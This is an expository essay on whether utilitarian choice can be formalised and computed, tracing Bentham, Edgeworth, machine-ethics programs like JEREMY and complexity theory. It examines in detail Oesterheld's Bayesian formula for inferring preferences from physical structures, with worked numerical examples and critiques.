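# Can utilitarian action be formally specified and computed from a predictive model of the world?

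## Utilitarian choice as a calculation

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of conduct depends on how much good it brings to everyone it affects. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classic form in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Act utilitarianism applies the standard to each act separately. In the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is right if and only if the total good for all, minus the total bad for all, is greater than the same net amount for any incompatible act open to the agent on that occasion. Everyone's good counts the same. (Historians disagree about whether the early writers had single acts in mind or general rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism*.)

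The definition does not specify what is good. Hedonistic utilitarians hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Preference utilitarians hold that the right act maximises the total satisfaction of preferences. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, both views hold that only consequences make an act right and that only well-being makes consequences good, so they differ only in their account of well-being. They diverge when people want things that will bring them no pleasure, as when a dying man wants his children to prosper after his death.

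Either way, the theory seems to require a sum. Whether it specifies a definite sum, and whether anyone could compute it, depends on what is being added up.

### The formula and its inputs

Agents seldom know exactly what their acts will lead to. Many utilitarians therefore work with expected consequences, which on the definition in Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, are the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Let h stand for a history, meaning one complete course of the world over all time steps, and let a stand for an act. The instruction is then to choose, from the set A of available acts, the act with the greatest value of

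V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × W(h)

Here P(h | a) is the probability of history h if the agent does a, W(h) is the welfare that h contains, and Σₕ means "add up over all histories". For a utilitarian, W is itself a sum over n individuals:

W(h) = u₁(h) + u₂(h) + … + uₙ(h)

Nobody can evaluate this without five inputs:

- a set of acts from which the agent chooses;
- a world model, which is a formal description that yields, for each act, the histories that may follow and their probabilities;
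- a list of the individuals who count;
- a utility function for each individual, which gives every history a number expressing how far it satisfies that individual's preferences (a hedonist would put net pleasure in its place);
- a welfare function, which combines all the utilities into one number or ranking.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* lists six features of the classical theory, which correspond quite well to parts of the formula. Consequentialism makes W depend only on the history. Hedonism settles what u measures, and aggregation adds up the individual values of u. Maximising selects the act with the greatest value. Impartiality gives everyone's u the same weight, and inclusivity affects how many individuals are counted. None of the six supplies the world model or the set of acts, which have to come from outside moral theory.

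### Two acts, three people, two outcomes

Suppose a town council votes on whether to build a road across a meadow. If it approves the road, the road will probably be built, though the funding could fall through. If it refuses, the meadow will probably stay, though the regional government could overrule the town. The outcome affects three people: a baker, a commuter and a birdwatcher.

| | Road goes ahead | Meadow stays | Status |
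|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's utility | 6 | 1 | assumed |
| Commuter's utility | 5 | 2 | assumed |
| Birdwatcher's utility | 0 | 7 | assumed |
| Total welfare | 11 | 10 | calculated |
| Probability if the council approves | 0.8 | 0.2 | assumed |
| Probability if the council refuses | 0.1 | 0.9 | assumed |

Approving is worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.8 and refusing is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, so the council should approve.

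The arithmetic is simple, but its result depends on earlier choices about whose utilities to count, how to scale them and which acts to compare. If we add a hare that lives in the meadow, with utility 0 if the road goes ahead and 2 if it does not, the totals become 11 and 12, and refusing now has the higher expected total, by 11.9 to 11.2. If we leave the hare out and double the birdwatcher's utilities, to 0 and 14, refusing wins again, by 16.4 to 12.2, although his preferences have not changed. As Oesterheld (2018) points out in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, a utility function and its double represent the same preferences, but the doubled one weighs more in a sum. A third act, such as a route around the meadow, might beat both, but the calculation would not reveal that it had been left out.

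Both acts can lead to the same two histories, so the difference in the acts' expected value is (0.8 − 0.1) × (11 − 10) = 0.7. The same act would be best under any probabilities that make the road more likely with approval than without it. This is because there are only two histories. With more, the exact probabilities can determine which act is best.

### From Bentham to the first programs

Bentham described such a procedure in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He named seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that more of the same kind will follow), purity (the chance that the opposite kind will not follow) and extent (the number of people it affects). For each person concerned, one adds up the immediate and later pleasures that the act seems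 to produce and subtracts the immediate and later pains. One then adds up the results for everyone.

Bentham's chapter already contains most of the modern formula. Certainty corresponds to probability, and extent corresponds to the list of individuals. But the chapter has no unit, because Bentham explained which quantities to add without explaining how to measure any of them. He did not expect anyone to follow the process strictly before every moral judgment, and thought it enough to keep it in view and come as near to it as one could. Later utilitarians discussed at length whether a theory can set a standard of right action that nobody uses to make choices.

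The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth tried to supply a unit of pleasure. *Edgeworth's Mathematization of Social Well-Being* (Yee, 2023) describes how he applied the calculus of variations to social well-being in an 1877 monograph. This technique finds the best whole curve, where ordinary calculus finds the best single number. In 1879, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, he defined the greatest possible happiness as the greatest possible value of the triple integral ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, taken over sentient individuals (n), moments of time (t) and degrees of pleasure (p). His unit of degree is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he treated all such increases as equal, for every kind of pleasure and every person. A pleasure three noticeable steps above zero, enjoyed by ten people, is therefore worth as much as a pleasure one step above zero, enjoyed by thirty people for the same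 time.

Edgeworth offered this as an axiom, and a lot depends on it. He added the postulate that each further portion of wealth brings a person less extra pleasure than the one before. He then imagined giving out wealth in small portions, each to whoever would gain most from it. People with equal capacity for pleasure end up with equal shares, and people with greater capacity end up with more. These results follow from his assumptions. But Edgeworth also supposed that capacity for pleasure rises with what he called evolution, and he granted that some applications depended on "supposed, rather than ascertained, differences of capacity". A reader who rejects that supposition has no reason to accept the unequal shares, even if the calculus is correct. Later economists kept the mathematical tools and dropped the moral theory. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary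 utilitarianism*, traces this separation to Joseph Schumpeter and regards it as gutting Edgeworth's system.

Computer scientists returned to the sum a century later, when they began to ask how a robot should behave. *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991) says that to reason about consequences, a robot would need to be able to describe the current situation, generate possible actions, predict the situation each action would bring about, and evaluate that situation. Gips treated only the evaluation as ethical, and wrote it as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or goodness for person i and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. The weights depend on the moral outlook. An egoist gives himself 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Someone who worries that the plain sum is unjust to the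 unlucky could give more weight to people who are badly off.

Gips saw that the formula leaves open who counts as a person (he asked about fetuses, people in terminal comas, whales and robots) and how to predict happiness in a form that can be compared, let alone added up, across individuals. He therefore thought that theories built on moral rules were more promising for machines, though conflicts between rules worried him too. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, a Reducing Suffering essay that began as part of Oesterheld's paper, defends the opposite ranking on the grounds that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise and more likely to have intuitively bad results. The disagreement is partly about whether it is more acceptable to leave open how to resolve conflicts between rules or how to get the numbers for a utilitarian sum.

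*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a working program named after Jeremy Bentham that implements hedonistic act utilitarianism. For each action, the user enters the name of each person it affects, then picks one of five levels from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable" and one of three levels of likelihood. JEREMY converts the first choice to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two, adds up the products for all the people, and displays the action with the highest total. For example, if a proposed road is very likely to please a baker greatly, please a commuter somewhat and displease a birdwatcher greatly, approving it scores 1.6 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.8.

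JEREMY assigns a probability to each person's pleasure separately, whereas the choice formula assigns one to each whole history. This difference doesn't affect the result for a plain sum, because the expected value of a total equals the total of the expected values. It would matter for a welfare function sensitive to inequality, because such a function depends on which levels of pleasure occur together in the same history.

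Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as people can, given the same data, because it does the arithmetic strictly and impartially and can consider every action. This conclusion depends mainly on the condition about data, since JEREMY's user provides the acts, the people, the predictions and the pleasures, and its programmers chose the numbers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The team abandoned the approach because they shared the common view among ethicists that the theory can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five. They moved on to a system that weighs several duties against one another. Consequentialist designs continued in robotics, however. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) proposed adding a layer to existing robot controllers that evaluates a prospective behaviour before the robot executes it.

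### Well defined, computable, tractable

People who ask whether one can compute utilitarianism may have any of three different questions in mind.

The formula may not be well defined, because its inputs may not fix an answer. If an agent has infinitely many acts, with values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, every act is worse than the next and none is best. If the sum over individuals has infinitely many terms, it may grow without limit, or its value may depend on the order in which the terms are added; Oesterheld acknowledges both possibilities for his own version of the formula. An input may also be missing, as when nobody has said whether the hare counts.

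Is the utilitarian choice computable in principle, meaning that some mechanical method would find it in finitely many steps, given as much time and memory as the method needs?

Is it tractable? Here the concern is cost, and whether the method finishes within a realistic number of steps as the problem gets bigger.

Every tractable problem is computable, and every computable problem is well defined, but the reverse is not true in either case. A proof that no computer could finish the calculation in a practical amount of time would not change the definition of the right act. A program that returns an answer within a second, as JEREMY does, is little evidence that utilitarian action can be computed if its user had to enter all the difficult parts.

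The last two questions have an exact theory behind them. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgment and that ends with an answer. Computer scientists define this precisely using the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a device that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Almost all of them accept that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that an algorithm can describe.

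Some precisely defined questions cannot be answered by any algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program does not always settle this, since a program that has not stopped after a billion steps might stop at the next one. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the question for every program (Stenseke, 2023, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*). In the usual argument, we suppose that such an algorithm, H, exists. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it read its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs for ever". When D reads its own text, whatever H answers about D is false, so H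 cannot exist.

Some problems, such as the halting problem, are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Such a problem could arise in ethics. Suppose an act starts a machine, and people benefit only if the machine eventually stops. A general method for valuing acts would then also solve the halting problem.

Where an algorithm does exist, complexity theory measures how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. If every ingredient has a fixed taste value and the values add up, a diner can walk along the bar once and take everything with a positive value, so a thousand ingredients take a thousand steps. But tastes interact, so pineapple and sun-dried tomato may each be delicious alone and foul together. If any combination can have any value, the diner has to consider every possible salad, and n ingredients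 allow 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Three ingredients allow only seven salads, but thirty allow 1,073,741,823, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second.

Faster hardware offers limited help against this growth, because each new ingredient doubles the work. A diner who could imagine a billion salads per second would finish fifty ingredients in 13 days, sixty in about 37 years (Stenseke's text has 37 billion, evidently an error) and ninety in about 39 billion years. If the salads' values are completely arbitrary, no method can avoid checking every salad, since any one left out might be the best. The same count applies to a council that can adopt any combination of measures, if the measures interact. By contrast, picking the best single act from a list of n acts whose values are already known requires checking only n values.

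Computer scientists classify problems by this kind of growth. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and these are the problems usually called tractable. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly 1,000. Checking a proposed selection takes only a little addition, but finding one may require searching through exponentially many. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP differ, and hence that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nobody has proved it.

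PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can reuse memory, unlike time, to check one possibility after another. PSPACE therefore includes all of NP, and specialists believe it includes much more. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete.

These classifications are based on the hardest input of each size, so they describe what an algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. Stenseke notes that an NP-hard problem may still be manageable when inputs are small, or when running time grows rapidly with only one feature of the input and that feature stays modest. Many problems that are hard to solve exactly can also be approximated quickly with a known margin of error. Conversely, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of size n counts as tractable but is useless in practice.

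### Agents outside the world

Complexity theory assumes that a problem's input is already written down. The input to the choice formula usually comes from the agent-environment model of economics and game theory, which separates agents from their environment. The agents observe the environment and act on it, and the modeller specifies each agent's utility function in advance. Chess fits this model well because the players are outside the board, no move can damage a player's brain, and nothing that happens in the game changes what counts as winning.

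Oesterheld grants that economists have done very useful work with utilitarian formulas of this type. The best known is John Harsanyi's, which adds up the utilities of a given set of agents; Gips's formula puts weights on them. Oesterheld objects that both formulas take the agents, and how well each of them fares, as part of the description of the world, when in reality a brain obeys the same physical laws as everything else and preferences result from processes inside it. A model that separates thoughts from matter therefore doesn't specify which objects count or what utility function a given object has.

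No model includes everything, and for many purposes an economist can compute the sum for a town using the list of residents from the register. But the register then determines whose utility counts, which the formula was supposed to do, and the example of the hare showed that one more entry can reverse the verdict. The problem is harder in a world without a register. Oesterheld shows a snapshot of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, in which it is unclear what the agents are or what they prefer. He proposes inferring utility functions from the physical structures themselves. A complete physical description of the town would pose the same problem, since it would list particles and their motions but not the baker or the baker's 6.

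## Reading preferences from physical structure

A list of particles includes everything the baker is made of, but it has no entry for the baker himself. Oesterheld proposes taking any physical object, asking which goals would have been good reasons to choose exactly that object, and treating the answer as the object's preferences. The proposal appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, online in 2015 and in print in 2016. His rule serves the same purpose as the town's register, but it applies to every object in the world, including stones, thermostats and the left half of the baker, and this generality causes most of its difficulties.

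### A world made of cells

Oesterheld replaces the physics of our universe with a simpler kind of world that he calls a cellular system. It consists of a countable set C of cells, a finite set S of possible cell states, and a function d that takes the state of the whole world at one time step and returns its state at the next. The cells need not form a grid, and a cell's next state may depend on distant cells as well as on its neighbours. Oesterheld made d deterministic for simplicity and expects no serious trouble in extending the definitions to random systems.

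A region (he calls it a space) is any finite set of cells. A structure is a region with a state for each of its cells, a snapshot of one part of the world. In a deterministic system, the initial state s fixes the whole history h, because h(0) = s and h(n) = d(h(n − 1)) for every later step n.

A region of eight cells, each either on or off, can hold 2⁸ = 256 structures. Nothing in the definitions marks any of them as alive or conscious. Moral philosophers usually base moral standing on a yes-or-no property, such as sentience, personhood or free will, but Oesterheld thinks these are all very hard to define for an arrangement of cells. He finds goal-directedness more promising because it comes in degrees and one can ask about it for any structure.

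### The intentional stance in reverse

His starting point is the intentional stance, a method of prediction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *Intentional Systems* (1971). One can predict what an object will do by applying the laws of physics to its parts (the physical stance), by assuming that it works as its designer intended (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett explains that someone using the intentional stance works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett later argued that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

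The strategy is more useful for some objects than for others, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) illustrate in *Agents and Devices*. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The strategy is much more useful for a neural network that plays the board game Go, because its mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

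Oesterheld reverses Dennett's strategy of predicting behaviour from goals. To study a very odd organism, he suggests putting it into different environments and seeing what it does to them. If some quantity goes up every time, the organism may be aiming at it. But entropy goes up almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so its increase is poor evidence of a preference for entropy. Some goals are also so complicated or specific that we would hesitate to attribute them to the organism even if they fitted its behaviour.

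Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, allows for both reservations. The hypothesis is that the goal is to maximise some utility function u, and the evidence is that a structure exists at time step i:

P(u | structure at i) = P(structure at i | u) × P(u) / P(structure at i)

It is not obvious what the left-hand side means, because a purely physical world contains the structure but no hidden intention that the hypothesis could be right or wrong about. Oesterheld therefore equates the claim that u is the structure's goal with the claim that an imaginary entity chose the structure with the goal of maximising u. This replaces a vague question about intentions with a question about how probable a selection is.

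The likelihood, P(structure at i | u), is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wants to maximise u would put this structure in this region at step i. For a given u, the likelihoods of all the structures the region could hold add up to 1, so if very many structures serve u equally well, as with entropy, each has only a small likelihood.

P(u), the prior, is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, usually halving the weight for each additional bit of length. It penalises goals only for complexity, so a simple goal can have a high prior even if it is evil or banal.

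The denominator, P(structure at i), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all utility functions. Dividing by it makes the resulting probabilities, called posteriors, add up to 1 for each structure.

The evidence includes the time step because the same structure can occur twice. If a region is in exactly the same state at steps 10 and 500, then without the time step the two structures would share one utility function. Since that function would rate the whole history, neither could care about its own happiness without caring equally about the other's. Oesterheld considered having each function rate only the history from its structure's appearance onwards, but rejected this because the past can depend on what an agent does now, as in Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment in which an agent's choice has already been predicted.

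### Three goals for eight cells

In this example, only three utility functions could have led a chooser to a particular one of the 256 structures that eight cells can form. The priors and likelihoods below are assumed. The remaining prior probability, 383/1024, belongs to utility functions that would never lead a chooser to this structure.

| Utility function | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
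|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2 | 1/256 | 2/1024 | 2/11 |
| Simple goal | 1/8 | 1/16 | 8/1024 | 8/11 |
| Elaborate goal | 1/1024 | 1 | 1/1024 | 1/11 |

The constant function gives every history the same value. A chooser with this function has no reason to favour any structure, so it picks each with probability 1/256. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall a classical result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with whatever a system does. Under Bayes' theorem this counts against the constant function, because a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over 256 structures gives little to any one of them. Its probability falls from a prior of 1/2 to a posterior of 2/11. If no other function had favoured the structure, its posterior would have been 1. Oesterheld hopes to deal with meaningless structures in this way, since they are supposed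 to get high posteriors only for functions that express indifference.

This structure is one of sixteen that serve the simple goal equally well. It is therefore sixteen times as probable under the simple goal as under the constant function, which outweighs the simple goal's prior being only a quarter as large. The simple goal's posterior is 8/11. The method was designed for this kind of case, in which a goal is easy to state and the structure is unusually well suited to it.

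The elaborate goal is a long list of demands that only this structure can meet. It fits perfectly but ends with 1/11 because its prior is small. Without the prior it would have ranked first, and a goal like this can be constructed for any structure. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a similar result for behaviour. For any deterministic way of responding to inputs, there is a combination of goal and environment for which it is the only optimal one. For example, the environment could remove every chance of success if the system responded differently. They conclude that optimality alone does not separate agents from other systems, and their framework has no way to rank the possible interpretations. Oesterheld's prior ranks them, so his result depends heavily on it.

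### From one structure to the whole history

The welfare of a structure in history h is the average of the values that all utility functions give to h, weighted by their posteriors:

U(structure at i) = Σᵤ P(u | structure at i) × u(h)

Suppose that a goal is worth 1 when the history h fulfils it and 0 otherwise, and that the constant function is 0. The structure's welfare is then 8/11 in a history that fulfils only the simple goal and 1/11 in one that fulfils only the elaborate goal. Oesterheld calls this average expected utility, but he does not think it estimates an actual utility, because only the structure exists and there is no further fact about its welfare beyond the average.

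To obtain the welfare of the world, he adds this up for every structure that ever exists:

W(h) = Σᵢ Σ_R Σᵤ P(u | structure in R at i) × u(h)

Here i runs over all time steps, R over all finite regions and u over all utility functions. The formula needs no separate list of individuals because it includes every finite region at every time step. It supplies three of the five inputs to the utilitarian choice (the individuals, their utility functions and the welfare function). The other two, the available acts and the probabilities of histories, must come from elsewhere.

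The number of terms is large even in tiny worlds. Eight cells form 255 non-empty regions, so a history of 100 steps contains 25,500 structures. A hundred cells form more than 10³⁰ regions at each step.

Constant utility functions can affect decisions when different histories contain different structures. Oesterheld describes these functions as irrelevant to decisions, which is correct for a single structure, because a constant adds the same amount to every history in which the structure occurs. But if the constant is 1, a wholly indifferent structure contributes 1, whereas the example structure's indifferent part contributes only 2/11. The total could then rise when meaningless structures replace organised ones. Setting all constants to 0 would prevent this, but it is an additional decision about the scale of utility, and Oesterheld sets aside the problem of putting different individuals'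 utilities on one scale.

### The choice of language and the imaginary chooser

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose a different language expresses the elaborate goal in four fewer bits, which raises that goal's prior from 1/1024 to 1/64, while the other two priors stay the same. The posteriors become 1/13 for the constant function, 4/13 for the simple goal and 8/13 for the elaborate goal. The elaborate goal replaces the simple goal as the most probable, although no cell in the structure has changed.

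The standard reply is that a program written in one general-purpose language can run in another with a translator of fixed length, so program lengths can differ only by a limited amount. Orseau and colleagues observe that the bias from the prior quickly vanishes as one watches a system for longer. In Oesterheld's formula, though, the only evidence about each structure is a single snapshot. A snapshot of a brain may contain enough information to outweigh the choice of language, but a snapshot of eight cells contains only eight bits.

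Oesterheld accepts that the priors are ultimately subjective and that his moral rule varies with them. A scientist with a poor prior can make predictions, find that they fail and improve. If, as Oesterheld holds, there is no actual utility to be wrong about, no similar test could reveal that someone had chosen the wrong language here. This weakens the defence that all reasoning from evidence requires a prior.

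Abel and colleagues argue more generally for this kind of relativity. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on an arbitrary prior commitment. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, unless we add a principle that excludes such goals as meaningless. Oesterheld avoids choosing a boundary by including every region, but his preference for short programs is the sort of extra principle they have in mind, so their argument seems to apply to it. Some principles may still be better than others, but a supporter of the formula needs a reason to use one language rather than another.

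The Solomonoff prior also rules out some ordinary preferences. It gives zero probability to every utility function that no program can compute, which is convenient because only countably many functions remain and the sum over u has a chance of converging. However, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* points out that requiring computability restricts preferences more than one might expect, because a computable function cannot depend too much on small differences. For example, someone might want humanity never to die out, with utility 1 if it never does and 0 if it does. No program can safely output 1 after reading a finite part of an infinite history, since extinction might come later, so the prior excludes the preference in this form.

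The likelihood requires a definition of approximately rational choice, which Oesterheld does not have. Decision theorists disagree about whether to judge an act by the results it causes or by the results it is evidence for, and he says specifying the likelihood seems to require resolving that dispute. He also doesn't settle how much the chooser knows. A chooser that can foresee the whole history will choose whatever works best in the circumstances that actually arise, while one that knows little will choose something versatile.

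The posteriors also depend on how often the chooser makes mistakes, and the example assumed it made none. If it instead ignores its goal half the time and picks one of the 256 structures at random, the simple goal's posterior falls from about 73 to 57 per cent, and the constant function's rises from about 18 to 27 per cent. The elaborate goal gets about 7 per cent, and the goals that were previously impossible share about 10 per cent.

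Orseau and colleagues give an explicit likelihood for a limited setting. They assume an agent that takes a best action except with some error probability, and they average over all possible error probabilities. If there is exactly one best action at each of ten steps and the system always takes it, the likelihood is 1/11. If the system had picked among four actions at random, the probability of the same sequence would be about one in a million. They also compare goals with the rival hypothesis that the system is a "device", whose responses to inputs can be described directly. But they assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, which Oesterheld's structures don't provide. His only counterpart to the device is the constant function.

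*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a stricter test. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of repeated choice in which the agent sees only part of the state. One checks whether a physical system's internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden part of a given POMDP's state, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and the POMDP's goal. This makes the attribution of beliefs and goals precise, but one must propose the POMDP first. The test also has no obvious way to handle agents that make mistakes, which include everyone whose preferences a utilitarian would normally count.

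### Which structures dominate the sum

Equating a goal with the purpose of a chooser gives odd results for tools. Very few arrangements of matter are good at driving nails, so a chooser who wanted nails driven would be much more likely than chance to pick a hammer. By Bayes' theorem, the hammer then gets a substantial posterior probability of wanting nails driven, although most people would attribute that goal to the carpenter.

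Evolution raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Animals' bodies are well suited to spreading genes, whether or not the animals want offspring. niplav (2023), a pseudonymous critic of preference utilitarianism, grants that evolution may be enough like an agent to have preferences but denies that we must therefore spend much of our resources on copying and storing DNA. He asks which physical structures have preferences and where in the world those preferences are. If behaviour alone determines what has preferences, he says, every physical system has them, and a system in equilibrium seems to have satisfied them. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism* can answer both questions for any given prior and likelihood, so his objection becomes that its answers attribute preferences to far too many things.

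*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because the behaviour becomes the criterion of agency, and that it leads people to grant moral status to mere imitations. Oesterheld considers structure as well as behaviour, but he still tests whether the structure suits a goal, and he denies that there is any further fact about what the structure really wants. His formula does not test for consciousness, which some people think moral status requires.

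Giving simple systems a little moral weight might not matter if the weight were small enough. Brian Tomasik, whose work on trivial systems influenced Oesterheld, takes this view in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*. He would give a thermostat's preference extremely little weight, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. He considers whether microscopic processes might still dominate because there are so many of them, and replies that complexity plausibly adds moral weight.

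Oesterheld's formula does not give complexity this role. The posteriors for each structure add up to 1, so if utilities lie between 0 and 1, no structure can contribute more than 1 at any time step. A mouse can reach that limit, but the posteriors for the thermostat in the example already assign 9/11 to real goals. If we count one region for each object, ten million such thermostats have about eight million times the influence of the mouse. Oesterheld mentions, but does not develop, an alternative in which utility functions do not compete, just as a patient can have several diseases at once. That would remove the limit and let a mouse have many preferences at full strength.

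Counting one region per object understates the number of entries, because the sum includes every region. Abel and colleagues cite an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. In Oesterheld's sum, the person, the person with the stick and the person with half the stick are all separate entries. If the eight-cell structure gains a ninth cell whose state makes no difference to any of the three goals, the number of possible structures doubles, so each likelihood falls by half and the posteriors stay at 2/11, 8/11 and 1/11. The larger region therefore has the same preferences as the smaller one, and the sum includes them twice. With ten irrelevant cells, it includes them 1,024 times.

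This may favour small beings. In a world of 100 cells, a being of ten cells is wholly contained in 2⁹⁰ regions, and a being of twenty cells in 2⁸⁰. On a rough count that treats all other cells as irrelevant, the smaller being therefore has 1,024 times the weight. But a large being's preferences may still be inferable from a region that lacks a few of its cells, which would increase its count. Without an exact likelihood, nobody can calculate which effect is greater.

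The worst case is a world in which nothing happens. Suppose eight cells are all off, and the goal of keeping as many cells off as possible has a prior of 1/64 and a likelihood of 1. If the constant function is the only alternative, the goal's posterior is 8/9. In a region of 100 cells, the constant function's likelihood drops to one in 2¹⁰⁰, and the goal's posterior is almost 1. If every cell stays off forever, nearly every large region then has a preference for emptiness that is fully satisfied, so few histories could score higher when utilities lie between 0 and 1.

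These numbers are assumptions, and another likelihood might avoid the result. But they illustrate Oesterheld's concern that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. niplav has a related worry about maximisation, that the being which most strongly prefers to exist might look nothing like a person. His example is an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

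### Divergence and incomputability

If there are infinitely many cells, every structure lies inside infinitely many finite regions, so the sum can become infinite within a single time step. It can also become infinite because an endless history has infinitely many steps. Oesterheld suggests comparing two such histories by subtracting one series from the other, term by term, and checking whether the differences add up to a positive number. If one history is better by 1 at every step, it counts as better even though both totals are infinite. Where this method gives no result, he would call the histories incomparable or about equally good.

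He also says that the formula is incomputable in theory and in practice. It sums over infinitely many structures and utility functions, and the Solomonoff prior is incomputable too. Applying the formula to our world would require translating it into actual physics and then obtaining full information about every particle. He presents it as a first step towards a specification and does not intend people to use it to make decisions.

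The incomputability also makes the formula hard to assess as a moral theory. Philosophers usually test a theory by working out what it recommends and asking whether they can accept it. Oesterheld notes that this is difficult here, so the formula may have serious hidden flaws, which he says might lead people to revise or discard it. Small examples can expose possible flaws, but only if someone first invents the missing probabilities.

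A computable prior would solve part of the problem. Orseau and colleagues discuss the speed prior, which depends on a program's running time as well as its length. But using it in their comparison of agents and devices may make almost everything look like an agent, because the method does not penalize agents for the computation they need to plan. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. This is reasonable for a predictive tool, but in a utilitarian sum it would change how much each being's preferences count.

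### Believing that one's preferences are fulfilled

A hedonist cares about the dying man's state of mind and not about how his children actually fare. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), a preprint without peer review, modifies the formula to suit a version of hedonism on which happiness means believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. For an agent a at step i, the new welfare is

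H(a at i) = Σᵤ P(u | a at i) × E[u(h) | a]

The only change is that E[u(h) | a] replaces u(h), the value of the actual history. E[u(h) | a] is the expected value of u, an average over possible histories weighted by how probable each is given that it contains this agent in this physical state. The idea is that an agent believes something if its physical state usually comes about through learning that it is true.

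In Oesterheld's example, Anna's main goal in life is to preserve the environment. Her brain carries traces of the books and statistics she has read, her visit to the Arctic and her conversations with experts. If most histories that contain a brain like hers have a damaged environment, the expected value is low and she counts as unhappy under the new formula. If the environment has in fact recovered without her finding out, her welfare is high under the original formula but not under the new one. For the eight-cell structure, suppose that the actual history fulfils only the simple goal, that only a quarter of the histories containing the structure fulfil that goal, and that none of them fulfils the elaborate goal. The structure's preference welfare is then 8/11 and its hedonic welfare is 2/11.

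Many hedonists would reject this definition of pleasure, since they usually mean a raw feeling and not a belief. Oesterheld lists several faults even for the kind of hedonism he has in mind. The formula gives a belief held for twenty years as much weight as one formed this morning, whereas winning the lottery makes people much happier at first than later. One could count only recent changes in belief, but that requires deciding which earlier structure was the same person. One could also give more weight to beliefs the agent is currently thinking about.

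A more basic fault is that the formula attributes to agents everything an ideal observer could infer from their bodies. A brain may contain decisive evidence that its owner cannot retrieve. Oesterheld suggests looking at the algorithm the brain carries out and ignoring irrelevant physical detail, though he admits that it is hard to tell which algorithm a physical system is carrying out. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) offers a formal test for part of this task. A system passes if some function from its physical states to probability distributions lets us interpret it consistently as reasoning by Bayes' theorem. According to McGregor and colleagues, the conditions for such an interpretation are relatively weak, and where one exists it is not unique. It is therefore as easy to attribute beliefs too widely as it is to attribute preferences too widely.

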